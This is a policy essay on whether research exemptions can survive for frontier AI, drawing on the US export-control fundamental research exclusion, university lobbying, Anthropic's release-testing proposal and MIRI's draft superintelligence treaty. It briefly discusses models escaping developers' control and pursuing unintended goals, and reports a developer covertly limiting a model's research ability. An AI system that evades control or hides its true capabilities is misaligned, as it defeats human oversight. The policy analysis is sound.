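# Can a research-only exemption survive for frontier AI models? What export controls show

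## How export controls treat research

Laws on dangerous AI models often put duties on whoever releases a model and exempt research. Can such an exemption survive for the most capable models, and what do four decades of a similar exemption in US export controls suggest?

Export controls are rules about which goods, software and know-how may leave a country and who may receive them. Governments use them mostly to keep militarily useful things from rival states. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover things with both civil and military uses. Weapons come under separate State Department rules, and a few other agencies have their own controls, for example on nuclear technology.

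### What counts as an export

Under BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the EAR, nearly every item in the United States and nearly every US-origin item elsewhere is "subject to the EAR". An item can be a physical object, software, or technology, which here means roughly the information needed to develop, make or use something.

An activity can be subject to the EAR without requiring a license, which is BIS's authorization for an export or another regulated activity. BIS keeps a list of sensitive items, the Commerce Control List, and an exporter works out whether it needs a license from the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. The rules also contain license exceptions, which let an exporter proceed without applying if it meets stated conditions.

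Sending something out of the country is an export. Releasing technology or source code (the human-readable text of a program) to a foreign person inside the United States is also an export, called a *deemed export*. A release happens when a foreign person inspects an item and the inspection reveals the technology, or when someone shares the technology in speech or writing. A whiteboard conversation in Ohio with a Chinese citizen can therefore be an export to China. The U.S. Code's *Definitions*, part of the statute behind the EAR, also count such a release as an export, so the rule does not rest on BIS's regulations alone.

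BIS defines a foreign person as anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident (a green-card holder) or a protected individual such as a refugee. Foreign companies and governments count too. BIS treats a deemed export as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A deemed export to an Iranian-born engineer who later became a Canadian citizen is therefore an export to Canada, while one to an Iranian citizen who came directly from Iran on a student visa is an export to Iran. BIS may require a license for one and not the other.

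The deemed export rule does not cover object code, the compiled form of a program, which computers run but people cannot easily read. A foreign student in the United States can therefore run a compiled program even when reading its source code would require a license.

### Where the research exclusion came from

A rule like that is hard to apply in a university laboratory, where students and visitors come from many countries and much of the work consists of showing one another things. *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, a 1985 editorial in the American magazine *Physics Today*, traced the dispute over what to do about this to a 1976 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon.

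In 1982 the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored a study by the National Academy of Sciences, led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. The Corson panel accepted that a significant amount of American technology had reached the Soviet Union by many routes, but judged universities and open scientific communication to be minor ones.

The panel's finding became the background to the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, known as National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) and dated 21 September 1985. The directive covers federally funded fundamental research at colleges, universities and laboratories. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied work in science and engineering whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, as distinct from proprietary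 research and from industrial development, design and production, whose results ordinarily stay restricted.

Under the policy, the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Where national security requires control, the government is to use classification, its formal system for making information secret. Each agency must decide before it awards a grant or contract whether the work needs classifying, and must review its awards periodically afterward. If it does not classify the work, it may not restrict how researchers conduct or report it, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

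This gave scientists a clear rule. The government could classify a project, openly and preferably in advance, or leave it alone. It gave up the option of declaring unclassified work too sensitive to discuss with foreigners. *Physics Today* called the directive a milestone.

The exception for statutes is large, though, because export control law is itself a statute. The directive alone could not settle whether a professor needed an export license, so researchers had to look to the EAR. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned soon afterward that the directive, read with the memorandum sent with it to Cabinet officers, contained a loophole for the administration.

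The directive has nonetheless lasted. In 2001 Condoleezza Rice, then the national security adviser, wrote that it "shall remain in effect" while the new administration reviewed its export controls (*Condoleezza Rice Letter on NSDD 189*). In March 2026 the law firm Mayer Brown still described it as current, but told universities not to assume that the situation would stay the same (*Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities*).

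### The test in force today

The EAR's version is the *fundamental research exclusion* in section 734.8, whose present wording dates from 2016. Technology or software is not subject to the EAR if it arises during, or results from, fundamental research and the researchers intend to publish it. A license exception is a permission under the rules, whereas work that meets this test falls outside the rules altogether, so the researcher doesn't have to file anything or wait for approval.

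To qualify for the exclusion, work must first be fundamental research. BIS defines this as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly within their community. "Ordinarily" refers to the normal practice for that kind of work. The definition does not depend on whether the subject is dangerous or how close the work is to application. Unlike NSDD-189, the exclusion is not limited to universities or federally funded research. Companies can use it too, which matters for AI because they do most of the frontier work.

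The next condition is intent to publish. BIS considers researchers to have this intent to the extent that they are free to publish without restriction. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, research intended for publication qualifies even if no journal ever accepts it.

Some kinds of review before publication leave this intent intact:

- A review may check that a paper would not damage patent rights, if it causes no more than a temporary delay.
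- A sponsor may check that a paper does not accidentally give away proprietary information that the sponsor itself supplied.
- Scientists at federal agencies and federally funded research centers may go through their employer's usual clearance.
- Researchers may volunteer for US government review, provided that the research comes out in line with that review and any controls that follow from it.

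Last, the researchers must not have accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. Accepting a restrictive clause in a sponsorship contract can take a project out of the exclusion even if the sponsor never invokes the clause. The results qualify once all the restrictions have expired or been removed. For government-funded work under specific security controls, the results qualify once the researchers have satisfied the controls and are free to publish. A general reminder in a grant that the government may classify things, or that export laws exist, is not a specific control and does not disqualify the results.

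The exclusion also lapses for any result that a researcher, university or company decides to keep proprietary. That result is subject to the EAR from the decision onward.

Under Section 734.7 of the EAR, unclassified technology or software counts as published, and so is not subject to the regulations, when someone has made it available to the public without restrictions on its further dissemination. Someone can do this by putting it in an open library, distributing it at an open conference or posting it on a public website. Sending a manuscript to foreign co-authors, editors or reviewers also counts if the intention is to make it public on acceptance. Even after being posted online, certain encryption software remains subject to the EAR unless it meets extra conditions, and so do files for making firearms that are ready to go into a computer-controlled machine tool or a 3D printer. The gun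 files are a suggestive precedent for AI, because model weights look rather more like a file that makes a working gun part than an article that explains how a gun works, which can be published freely.

### What stays controlled

The exclusion covers what comes out of research, but not controlled technology or software that someone brings in. BIS says in a note to section 734.8 that the exclusion does not apply to items subject to the EAR that someone releases for use in fundamental research. A laboratory that plans to publish all its results may therefore still need a license to show a foreign student a supplier's confidential design.

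Sensitive equipment also stays controlled in a university, because the exclusion covers only technology and software. Working next to a controlled instrument or looking at it is not by itself a deemed export, but an inspection that reveals controlled technology is one.

Items shipped abroad for research are still exports. If a group builds a prototype sensor and writes a paper about it, the group can send the paper to a partner laboratory in any country without a license. Before sending the sensor to the same laboratory, the group has to check the control list, the destination and the recipient, as a manufacturer would.

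### A student in the laboratory

A doctoral student from China who is in the United States on a student visa is a foreign person. If she joins a university group that designs radio chips, any controlled technology or source code the group releases to her counts as an export to China.

Suppose a Chinese student joins a research group that intends to publish its results and whose funder has placed no restrictions on them. She needs no license to take part. She can attend meetings, read drafts and work on unfinished designs, because the research exclusion covers technology that arises during the research as well as the final results. If her professor decides to hold back one of the designs for a start-up, that design becomes subject to the EAR. If the control list restricts it for China, explaining it to her requires a license.

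Now suppose the group still means to publish everything, but a chip company lends it the source code of a simulation program, and that code is on the control list. The code did not arise from the group's research, so the exclusion does not cover it. Letting her read it would be a deemed export, and the university may need a license, depending on why the code is on the list, whether BIS restricts it for China and whether a license exception applies. If she were Canadian, the answer might well be different. The university can apply for the license or keep the code away from her under a *technology control plan*, a written plan for keeping controlled technology from people who may not receive it. Or the company can supply only the compiled program, which she can run without a deemed export. The group's own results stay free of the controls as long as the company claims no control over publication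 beyond checking for its own secrets.

Finally, suppose the group uses no outside code, but the contract lets the sponsor veto publication. Because the researchers have accepted a restriction for proprietary reasons, the exclusion no longer covers any of the results. The veto alone does not create a license requirement, but the group must now check whether the control list restricts each design for China. If the designs are not restricted, the student will probably carry on as before. If they are, discussing them in an ordinary group meeting with her present can be an unlicensed export. The exclusion applies again if the sponsor gives up its veto.

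The chip physics is the same in all these cases, and so is the risk that the student takes a design home. The legal answer depends on where the information came from and what somebody signed. This makes the test fairly easy for a university's lawyers to apply, but it does not measure danger at all. The White House accepted that in 1985 because the government could classify the dangerous cases.

### The terms for AI models

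A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Because this year's frontier model is next year's ordinary one, laws need a more stable definition. Several use the amount of computation that went into training the model, with a threshold of 10^26 operations, or a hundred million billion billion additions and multiplications. Computation measures ability only indirectly, but a developer can count it.

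*Model weights* are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable computers without the developer's knowledge. They can also alter it, which is much cheaper than training a model from scratch, and may remove its safeguards in doing so.

BIS tried to control model weights themselves in its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule gave certain weights their own entry on the control list, 4E091, and also covered foreign-made models modified by fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) or quantization (storing the numbers less precisely to save memory). BIS never enforced the rule and announced in May 2025 that it would drop it. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it, effective 19 November 2026. The entry for weights was also removed, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim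 Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The government can still control a model that has no entry of its own. BIS can send a company an *is-informed letter*, which tells that one company that a named activity needs a license, and the government's June 2026 order on models from the US developer Anthropic had no exemption for research.

An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download. Under section 734.7, software or technology on a public website with no limits on further dissemination counts as published and is therefore outside the EAR. If weights are software or technology, a developer can in principle remove a model from export control by releasing its weights to everyone, including the people the controls are meant to keep them from. Weights that a developer keeps as a trade secret are not published, and they don't qualify for the fundamental research exclusion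 either, because the developer has chosen to keep them proprietary.

Most people who use AI have remote access to a hosted model. They send requests over the internet to a model running on computers that the developer or a cloud company controls, and they never hold the weights. The developer can therefore watch for misuse, refuse a customer or switch the service off. Export rules built around the release of technology fit this arrangement poorly, because users benefit from the model without receiving it. Access that lets someone reach the weights themselves is different. BIS treats handing over a password or key much like handing over the technology it protects, if the person doing so knows that an unauthorized release will follow.

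Remote access to a *model* also differs from remote access to *chips*, where a customer rents computing power to train or run a model of its choice. The November 2026 rule concerns chips. It requires a license for advanced chips going to overseas data centers that will supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

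*Internal deployment* is a developer's use of its own model for real work without offering it to outsiders. A company might have its newest model write software or run experiments for months before any customer sees it. A law whose duties begin at release does not cover this use, even when the model does the same work as a commercial product. Export controls can apply before a public release, but only if someone sends a controlled item abroad or a foreign person receives controlled technology or source code. If the weights are controlled, this includes a foreign engineer on the company's own staff who can open the files.

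## The case for a broad research exemption

Universities have long defended the fundamental research exclusion, and they want it to go on covering AI. Two associations do most of the talking for them in Washington: the Council on Governmental Relations (COGR), which represents more than 225 research institutions, and the Association of American Universities (AAU), which has 69 members. Advocates of open-weight models want research left alone too, though they mean something wider by it. Put together, their argument goes roughly like this:

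1. Science gains more from speed and foreign talent than it loses by sharing.
2. Results spread anyway, so controls mostly slow the country that imposes them.
3. Making AI safe takes many outside researchers with wide access to models.
4. Universities rarely train frontier models, so exempting them costs little.

### Speed, and what spreads anyway

The fullest statement of the first two steps is the National Academies' *Beyond "Fortress America"* (2009), which predates modern AI. John Hennessy, then president of Stanford, and Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, led the committee behind it. *Hennessy urges Obama to overhaul export controls* reported that the two called the existing controls "broken". The committee reasoned that withholding know-how made sense in the Cold War, when the United States led in most fields and faced one main adversary. By 2009 many countries had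 excellent laboratories, and the bigger worry for the United States was making sure that science flowed in.

Researchers can't predict whom they will work with or what equipment they will need. Suppose a scientist at a seminar realizes that her apparatus could solve a foreign colleague's problem. If she needs a license to share the technical details, her offer is delayed by a month or more and probably lapses. The committee also found that some good scientists avoid controlled fields altogether because they fear they won't be able to publish or staff their laboratories. Nobody can count collaborations that never started, so the evidence for this part of the case consists of testimony and examples.

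The committee had firmer evidence on the spread of technology. In 1999 Congress moved commercial satellites onto the State Department's weapons list. The French manufacturer Alcatel Space responded by designing satellites without American controlled parts and launched the first in 2005. Other European companies followed, so the control had helped create foreign competition. Control lists also became outdated. The Commerce Department's list restricted computers above 0.75 teraflops (a weighted measure of trillions of operations per second), but eight linked processors of the kind in a PlayStation 3 could reach one teraflop.

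The committee wanted the president to keep the 1985 research exemption and add another for technology freely available on the world market, according to the American Institute of Physics summary *Reform Export and Visa Controls, Says Report* (2009).

AI entered the dispute in 2018, when the Commerce Department asked which emerging technologies it should control. AIP reported that the department's notice listed AI among 14 categories but excluded the products of fundamental research. In COGR's *Comment on Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2019), written with AAU and three other associations, the universities welcomed that exclusion. They also asked for no unilateral controls on any technology that is available or under development abroad, or where the control would harm American research.

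Taken literally, that test would rule out controls on almost everything in AI. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026) describes American companies releasing a frontier model every few months, with a Chinese open-weight model following close behind. But the universities' test leaves out how long a lead lasts. If a model is good at breaking into computers, a few months' delay gives defenders time to repair their software, which may matter a good deal.

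The universities have support from the Pentagon. In a letter opposing the SAFE Research Act, a proposal to cut federal funding from researchers with ties to certain foreign institutions, AAU quoted Defense Department guidance from August 2025 that the benefits of open research "greatly outweigh any security benefit achieved by placing controls on fundamental research". Other policymakers are less sure, and Mayer Brown described the premise behind the 1985 directive as under pressure, especially over China.

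Universities' best argument for a broad exemption is that their lawyers overreact to unclear rules. When BIS extended its restrictions to affiliates of listed foreign companies in 2025, universities had to work out who owned their foreign partners, and they faced penalties even for honest mistakes. COGR (2025), writing with AAU and another association, predicted that many would turn down partners whose ownership they couldn't verify. On this view, a narrow exemption protects less than its wording suggests, because universities will avoid research that might fall outside it. This is a lobby's prediction about a rule that was one month old, but it fits how people behave when they can be punished for mistakes but not for excessive caution.

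### The dependence on foreign researchers

For AI, the deemed export rule makes the point about talent concrete. International students earned nearly 60 percent of the AI-related PhDs that American universities awarded in the past decade, and more than half of the master's degrees, according to NSPC (2026), a policy center at the University of Virginia. If the exclusion disappeared and AI methods went on the control list, an ordinary AI group would have to check most of its doctoral students against it. (Some would turn out to be permanent residents, who are not foreign persons under the EAR, and others would come from countries that need no license.)

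Many of these people stay. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, reported in *Voices of Innovation* that about 74 percent of foreign-born graduates of top American AI doctoral programs planned to apply for permanent residency or citizenship. In 2020 the Paulson Institute, a think tank, estimated that Chinese researchers made up nearly a third of the world's top AI talent and that most worked for American companies and universities. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment followed up on 100 of these researchers who had been based in the United States and found that the vast majority were still at American institutions, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025). *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) describes American strength in AI as "built on Chinese talent".

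The American position is weakening, though. Between 2022 and 2025 the share of top AI researchers working in the United States fell from 46.4 to 34.2 percent, while China's share rose from 27.1 to 40.6 percent, according to Carnegie figures reported in The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. Stanford's annual AI Index found that the United States still has by far the most AI researchers and developers but that the inflow is "dramatically slowing", as Fortune (2026) reported. Both findings can be true because Carnegie counts only top researchers, while Stanford counts the whole workforce.

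Defenders of the exemption see the decline as a reason to protect what openness remains, but the exclusion was in force throughout the decline, which also has other causes. The Trump administration has made it harder for companies to hire foreign researchers while China has offered them visas and grants, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). Even so, for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one researcher had moved from the United States to China. China also trains more of its own researchers. Hsiao (2026), in *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline*, reported a study from Stanford and its Hoover Institution that found frontier researchers in China who had never trained, worked or published abroad.

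So ending the exemption could do a lot of damage, but keeping it may not retain many people. The movement of researchers between countries also has a drawback. Hoover's earlier study of the Chinese developer DeepSeek found that about a quarter of its researchers had studied in the United States and that most of those had returned home, which the study called a "one-way knowledge transfer".

### Access for safety research

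AI safety researchers with remote access to a model can question it and record its answers. But they generally need its weights to look inside it or check how easily a user could strip out its safeguards.

Remote access also lets a developer restrict a model without telling the outsiders who study it. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew a policy that had covertly limited how far its new model, Claude Fable 5, could be used for AI research, after researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). While the policy was in force, an outsider measuring the model's research ability could have mistaken the hidden limit for the model's own weakness. A developer cannot secretly impose such a limit on a researcher who has a copy of the weights.

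This is a good argument for open-weight models, but it only partly supports an exemption. An exemption lets a developer share a model but doesn't entitle anyone to receive it, so it would not have helped the users of Fable 5.

### Who trains at the frontier

The fourth step depends mostly on money. According to the New York State Senate's summary, the sponsors of New York's RAISE Act, a bill on frontier models, said it covered only companies that had spent over $100 million on computing power for training. Few if any university projects come near that. A law could therefore exempt every university in the country and still cover all the developers it was written for.

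If the threshold already leaves universities out, they hardly need the exemption, and it would matter most to the companies that do the frontier training. The fact that universities rarely train at the frontier is a reason to exempt universities, but it doesn't justify a broad exemption, which usually covers research wherever it happens.

### Leaving research alone and regulating release

A more moderate version concedes that some models are too dangerous to release. It leaves research unrestricted but lets the government regulate release. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known proposal of this kind in June 2026, in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He had previously favored laws requiring companies only to disclose their safety practices and incidents. He now thinks the risks are too clear for disclosure alone, and compares frontier models to airplanes, which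 regulators test before allowing them to fly commercially.

Amodei asks for mandatory testing by a qualified third party for every model above a threshold of training computation. The tests would cover four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If a model presented unacceptable risks, the government could block or reverse its deployment. It could use this power only for those four risks, with protections against political favoritism. Developers would also have to secure their model weights and report serious incidents promptly. He says governments may need to go further if models come to resemble nuclear materials more than airplanes.

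The framework that Anthropic (2026) published alongside the essay covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in several laws, and that also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It has no separate research exemption because these thresholds already exclude universities and small companies. An agency could fine a developer for deploying a model with inadequately mitigated risks, forbid further deployments until the developer fixed the problem, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. Anthropic suggests the agency might have to go to court to do any of these.

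None of those remedies stops a company from training a model, but the framework would regulate development in other ways. Developers would have to secure their whole development environment and publish a risk report every six months that covers internal models substantially riskier than those they sell. Anthropic also mentions models that a company "deploys internally", but doesn't settle whether an agency could forbid that. The question matters most for automated research, the fourth of Amodei's risks, which doesn't require releasing a model.

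Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of wanting strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The Washington Examiner's opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* made that accusation and treated the proposal as a restriction on open-source competitors.

Whatever the motive, a release gate burdens open-weight developers more than companies that host their models. A host can add safeguards after a bad test result, but a developer can't add them to weights it has already published. Open-weight developers also see publishing the model as part of open research, so a law that exempts research but controls release still restricts the part they care about.

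### The universities and the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a rule of this kind in June 2025, when the first version of the RAISE Act barred developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta, IBM and the model-sharing company Hugging Face, wrote to lawmakers that month to oppose it. AI Alliance (2025) called the bill a likely "de facto ban" on large open-source models in New York, because a developer can't foresee or prevent everything other people do with a model it has given away. It also rejected training computation as a measure of danger, because smaller and more efficient models were already competing with the largest.

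Field (2025) reported in *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, an article for The Verge, that the Alliance bought advertisements in November under the title "The RAISE Act will stifle job growth". They cost between $17,000 and $25,000 and may have reached more than two million people. The Alliance's members include universities such as Cornell, New York University, Carnegie Mellon, Dartmouth, Northeastern and Notre Dame. Field asked them whether they knew they had become part of the campaign. Only Northeastern replied, and it offered no comment before publication.

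On this evidence, the universities only lent their names, perhaps without noticing. Field found no university that had approved the advertisements. Field noted that several have partnerships with AI companies, such as Northeastern's deal giving 50,000 people access to Anthropic's Claude, but that deal is a poor explanation for opposing the act, since Anthropic supported it.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed a rewritten act in December without the ban on risky releases. The advertisements probably had little to do with the ban's removal. They were cheap and had run for less than three weeks when Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that the ban was gone. A much better-connected group, the super PAC Leading the Future, was spending against one of the bill's sponsors.

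### Knowledge and working tools

The obvious objection is that the 1985 policy was about knowledge. Someone who reads a paper on radio chips still needs money, equipment and years to build one, whereas someone who downloads a model's weights has a working system. Even the existing exclusion exempts papers but not prototypes. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a companion to Amodei's essay, Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Anyone who had its weights could use the model to find them too.

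One reply is that makers of powerful tools shouldn't be held responsible when others misuse them. The *NY RAISE Act Veto Request* (2025) from NetChoice, a trade group of internet companies, observes that nobody holds a carmaker liable when a driver speeds, or a software company when a criminal writes a fraudulent letter on a word processor. That comparison settles who should be liable afterward, if the culprit can be found, but it is much less useful for dealing with an epidemic. Carmakers also have to meet safety standards before they sell a car, which is closer to what Amodei wants than to what NetChoice wants.

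Another reply is that code is a form of speech, but the court rulings it depends on support it only partly. The Alliance is right that a developer cannot control what users do with an open model, but that is also the reason opponents give for not releasing one.

The 2009 committee had a better answer. It wrote that lists of controlled items work reasonably well for things officials can identify, such as nuclear weapons, but poorly for knowledge. It accepted controls on a very small number of research areas with a "genuine risk of catastrophic terrorism", but hesitated to include even research on dangerous pathogens. It noted that governments strictly control transfers of the organisms themselves, while restricting research about them could lead to the deaths of people whom that research might save. The same approach to AI would control the weights of the most dangerous models but leave papers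 and methods unrestricted. That position is workable, and much narrower than the one the Alliance defends.

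## The case against any research exemption

The 2009 committee's approach works for AI only if the danger lies in the finished model and begins when the model leaves the lab. Two groups reject that premise. Some AI safety advocates think a model can do great harm before anyone releases it, and that research on better training methods brings such a model closer. Some members of Congress think a rival can gain the technology through open research, by reading the results and sending people to help produce them. The two groups agree on little else and would restrict quite different people.

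### Harm before release

When a company has trained a very capable model and is still testing it, a law that regulates release doesn't apply yet, and a broad research exemption could cover everything the company is doing. But thieves could copy the weights, and a stolen copy works as well as a published one. The company may already be using the model for its own work, including research on its successor. The model may also pursue goals its developers never intended, and be capable enough that they can't stop it.

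Good security would deal with most theft, and Amodei's framework would require it without stopping any research. Loss of control is harder to prevent, and it is the main worry of Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risk of human extinction from AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they argue that governments must act before a dangerous system exists. Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so a test of the finished model may come too late. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to police how people run it as well as how they train the next one.

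The strength of this argument depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of people at leading AI conferences, in which 38 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. The question assumed that AI would come to outperform people at every task, and the answers are only opinions. Still, a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify restrictions that would be absurd for radio chips.

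The best-known call for a ban is the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, published in October 2025. Its signatories want "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI vastly more capable than people, until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely and controllably. They include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Center for AI Safety counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates.

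The statement's text mentions only a ban on development, but one signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as a call for "superintelligence research to stop". Scientists can hardly agree that something is safe without studying it, so a ban on all research would make its own first condition, scientific agreement on safety, impossible to meet. A legislature would have to decide which research the ban covers.

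### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher and colleagues tried to decide exactly that. They wrote a treaty of fifteen articles, for the United States and China to sign first and other countries later. It would ban the development of superintelligence, which it defines as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Because nobody can test for that in advance, the working limits are amounts of training computation:

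- Below 10^22 operations, anyone may train a model without approval or monitoring.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, developers must submit their training code and data for review, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site.
- Above 10^24, the treaty bans training, though its technical body could make exceptions for things like safety evaluations and medical technology.

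The treaty would ban training runs starting at 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the 10^26 threshold in several existing laws. It would have forbidden DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, which took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. People could keep using existing models, but they couldn't put more than 10^23 operations into training them further.

Governments would enforce the limits by tracking chips. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. At full speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so someone cheating with the largest unmonitored cluster would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and about two years to reach 10^24.

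These limits wouldn't hold for long on their own, because researchers keep finding ways to train models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take about 1.2 × 10^22 (10^24 / 3^4) in four years. A few months later, anyone could train it without telling the inspectors. The treaty's technical body could keep lowering the thresholds, but it would eventually have to monitor home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2.

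So the draft also restricts research that would greatly improve general-purpose AI or make it much cheaper to train, methods for spreading training across scattered computers, and research on better AI chips. The technical body would sort this research into work governments must monitor and work they must ban. Countries could not fund, host, teach or publish the banned kind.

If this argument is right, a treaty that limited training but exempted research would stop working after a few years because of published papers. That is a much better argument against a research exemption than the risk of stolen weights, but it supports ending the exemption by treaty. The United States has little reason to end its exemption alone, since Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

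### What academics could still do

The limits on computation would leave most academic work unrestricted. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says that 16 H100s is about the size of a well-funded university laboratory's cluster. Groups with more chips could keep them in a monitored facility and use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modeling, would also remain unrestricted.

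The rules on algorithms have no such minimum size. A doctoral student who discovered a much cheaper way to train language models, using one rented chip, would have done restricted research. If the technical body then banned that line of work, her professor couldn't teach it. Making training more efficient is an ordinary aim of machine learning, and Scher and colleagues accept that the restriction may have to be "somewhat broad within AI". In an emergency, the body's director could also move the boundary immediately, though each change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China agreed to keep it. Universities that already turn down work for fear of the export rules would presumably avoid even permitted research near that boundary.

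A ban with no exemption also creates a difficulty for safety research. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the ban only after researchers have spent years solving alignment problems (making AI systems do what people intend). Researchers could study existing models in the meantime, but at some point they would need to know whether their methods work on stronger ones, which nobody could build without an exemption.

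### Secrecy

A ban on dangerous research needs secrecy rules, and the main precedent for them in MIRI's draft treaty is severe. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is "born secret", meaning it is restricted from the moment someone works it out, even a private citizen with no government contract, unless officials clear it for publication. The 1985 directive took nearly the opposite approach to federally funded science. MIRI's draft would also have governments penalize banned research and set up secure channels for reporting accidental discoveries. The treaty's technical body could arrange interviews with researchers and monitor where they work.

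American courts never settled whether the government can constitutionally treat private ideas as born secret. In 1979 it sued to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case as moot. Scher and colleagues also cite the State Department's controls on cryptography, an odd precedent because the government largely gave them up in 1996. Their most favorable example is the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed not to do certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA, but those guidelines were voluntary and the biologists wrote them themselves.

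AI know-how has also spread much further than bomb designs had in 1946. Scher and colleagues reply that the people who matter most are few, about 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. But they also estimate that 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and any of them might find the cheaper method.

They call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and concede that governments could abuse the power to track researchers. But they argue that the present course is worse, because whoever built an obedient superintelligence first might hold power that nobody could check. Someone who thinks extinction is a real possibility may well accept the restrictions, while someone who thinks superintelligence is distant or controllable will think they sacrifice a great deal for very little. Arguments about research policy won't settle that disagreement.

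### Research as help to a rival

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party examined research funded by the Defense Department in its September 2025 report, *Fox in the Henhouse*. The committee argues that open science depends on reciprocity, which China doesn't offer. This argument doesn't rely on any theory about superintelligence. Chinese policies urge scholars abroad to use foreign laboratories to support technology development in China and to file Chinese patents for discoveries made elsewhere. China has also restricted foreign access to its largest database of academic papers, and its policy of military-civil fusion is meant to bring civilian research results into weapons programs.

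The committee's best point is about the label "fundamental", which under the export rules doesn't depend on who the partner is. At the time of the report, the Pentagon didn't prohibit researchers it funded from doing fundamental research with companies on its own list of Chinese military companies. In another report that September, the Select Committee on the CCP wrote that labeling research fundamental "does not make it harmless".

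To measure the problem, the committee searched for papers published between June 2023 and June 2025 that acknowledged Defense Department funding or support and involved Chinese partners. It then identified the partners linked to China's defense research and industry. In December 2025, it and the House Intelligence Committee published similar figures for the Energy Department in *Investigation Reveals Energy Department Collaborated with China's Military on Research*.

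| Funding department | Papers with Chinese partners | American awards involved | Papers with defense-linked partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | about 1,400 | over 300 | over 700 |
| Energy | about 4,350 | over 730 | about 2,200 |

The committee's press release on the first report, *New Investigative Report Uncovers Billions in Taxpayer Money* (2025), raised the 700 to about 800 and put funding for the Defense Department projects at more than $2.5 billion. That figure doesn't measure how much money reached China. A paper that acknowledged both departments could appear in both rows, so adding the rows could count it twice.

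### What the counts show

The counts cover only published papers, and published information is outside the EAR, so they can't show that anything controlled reached China. To find a violation, the committee would need to know what the partners told each other privately, or what equipment they shared. The totals also aren't compared with all the papers the two departments funded, and they leave out what Americans learned from their Chinese colleagues.

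One example in the December report is a 2023 paper on electronic conductivity. Researchers at the Energy Department's Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the University of Tennessee wrote it with China Electronic Technology Group, a state-owned defense conglomerate that the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company two years earlier. The main concern is whatever the company's staff learned while working on the paper, since the company could have read the paper anyway.

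The committee's individual cases are better evidence. A Duke University laboratory with Air Force funding built a prototype "invisibility cloak" that deflected microwaves. According to the committee, Ruopeng Liu, a Chinese doctoral student on the project, allegedly passed proprietary research to China, and Chinese state media later reported mass production of similar materials for stealth. If the allegation is true, the exclusion didn't cover the transfer, because it doesn't apply to proprietary research. Openness still gave him the opportunity, since Duke faculty had approved the collaboration with a Chinese laboratory.

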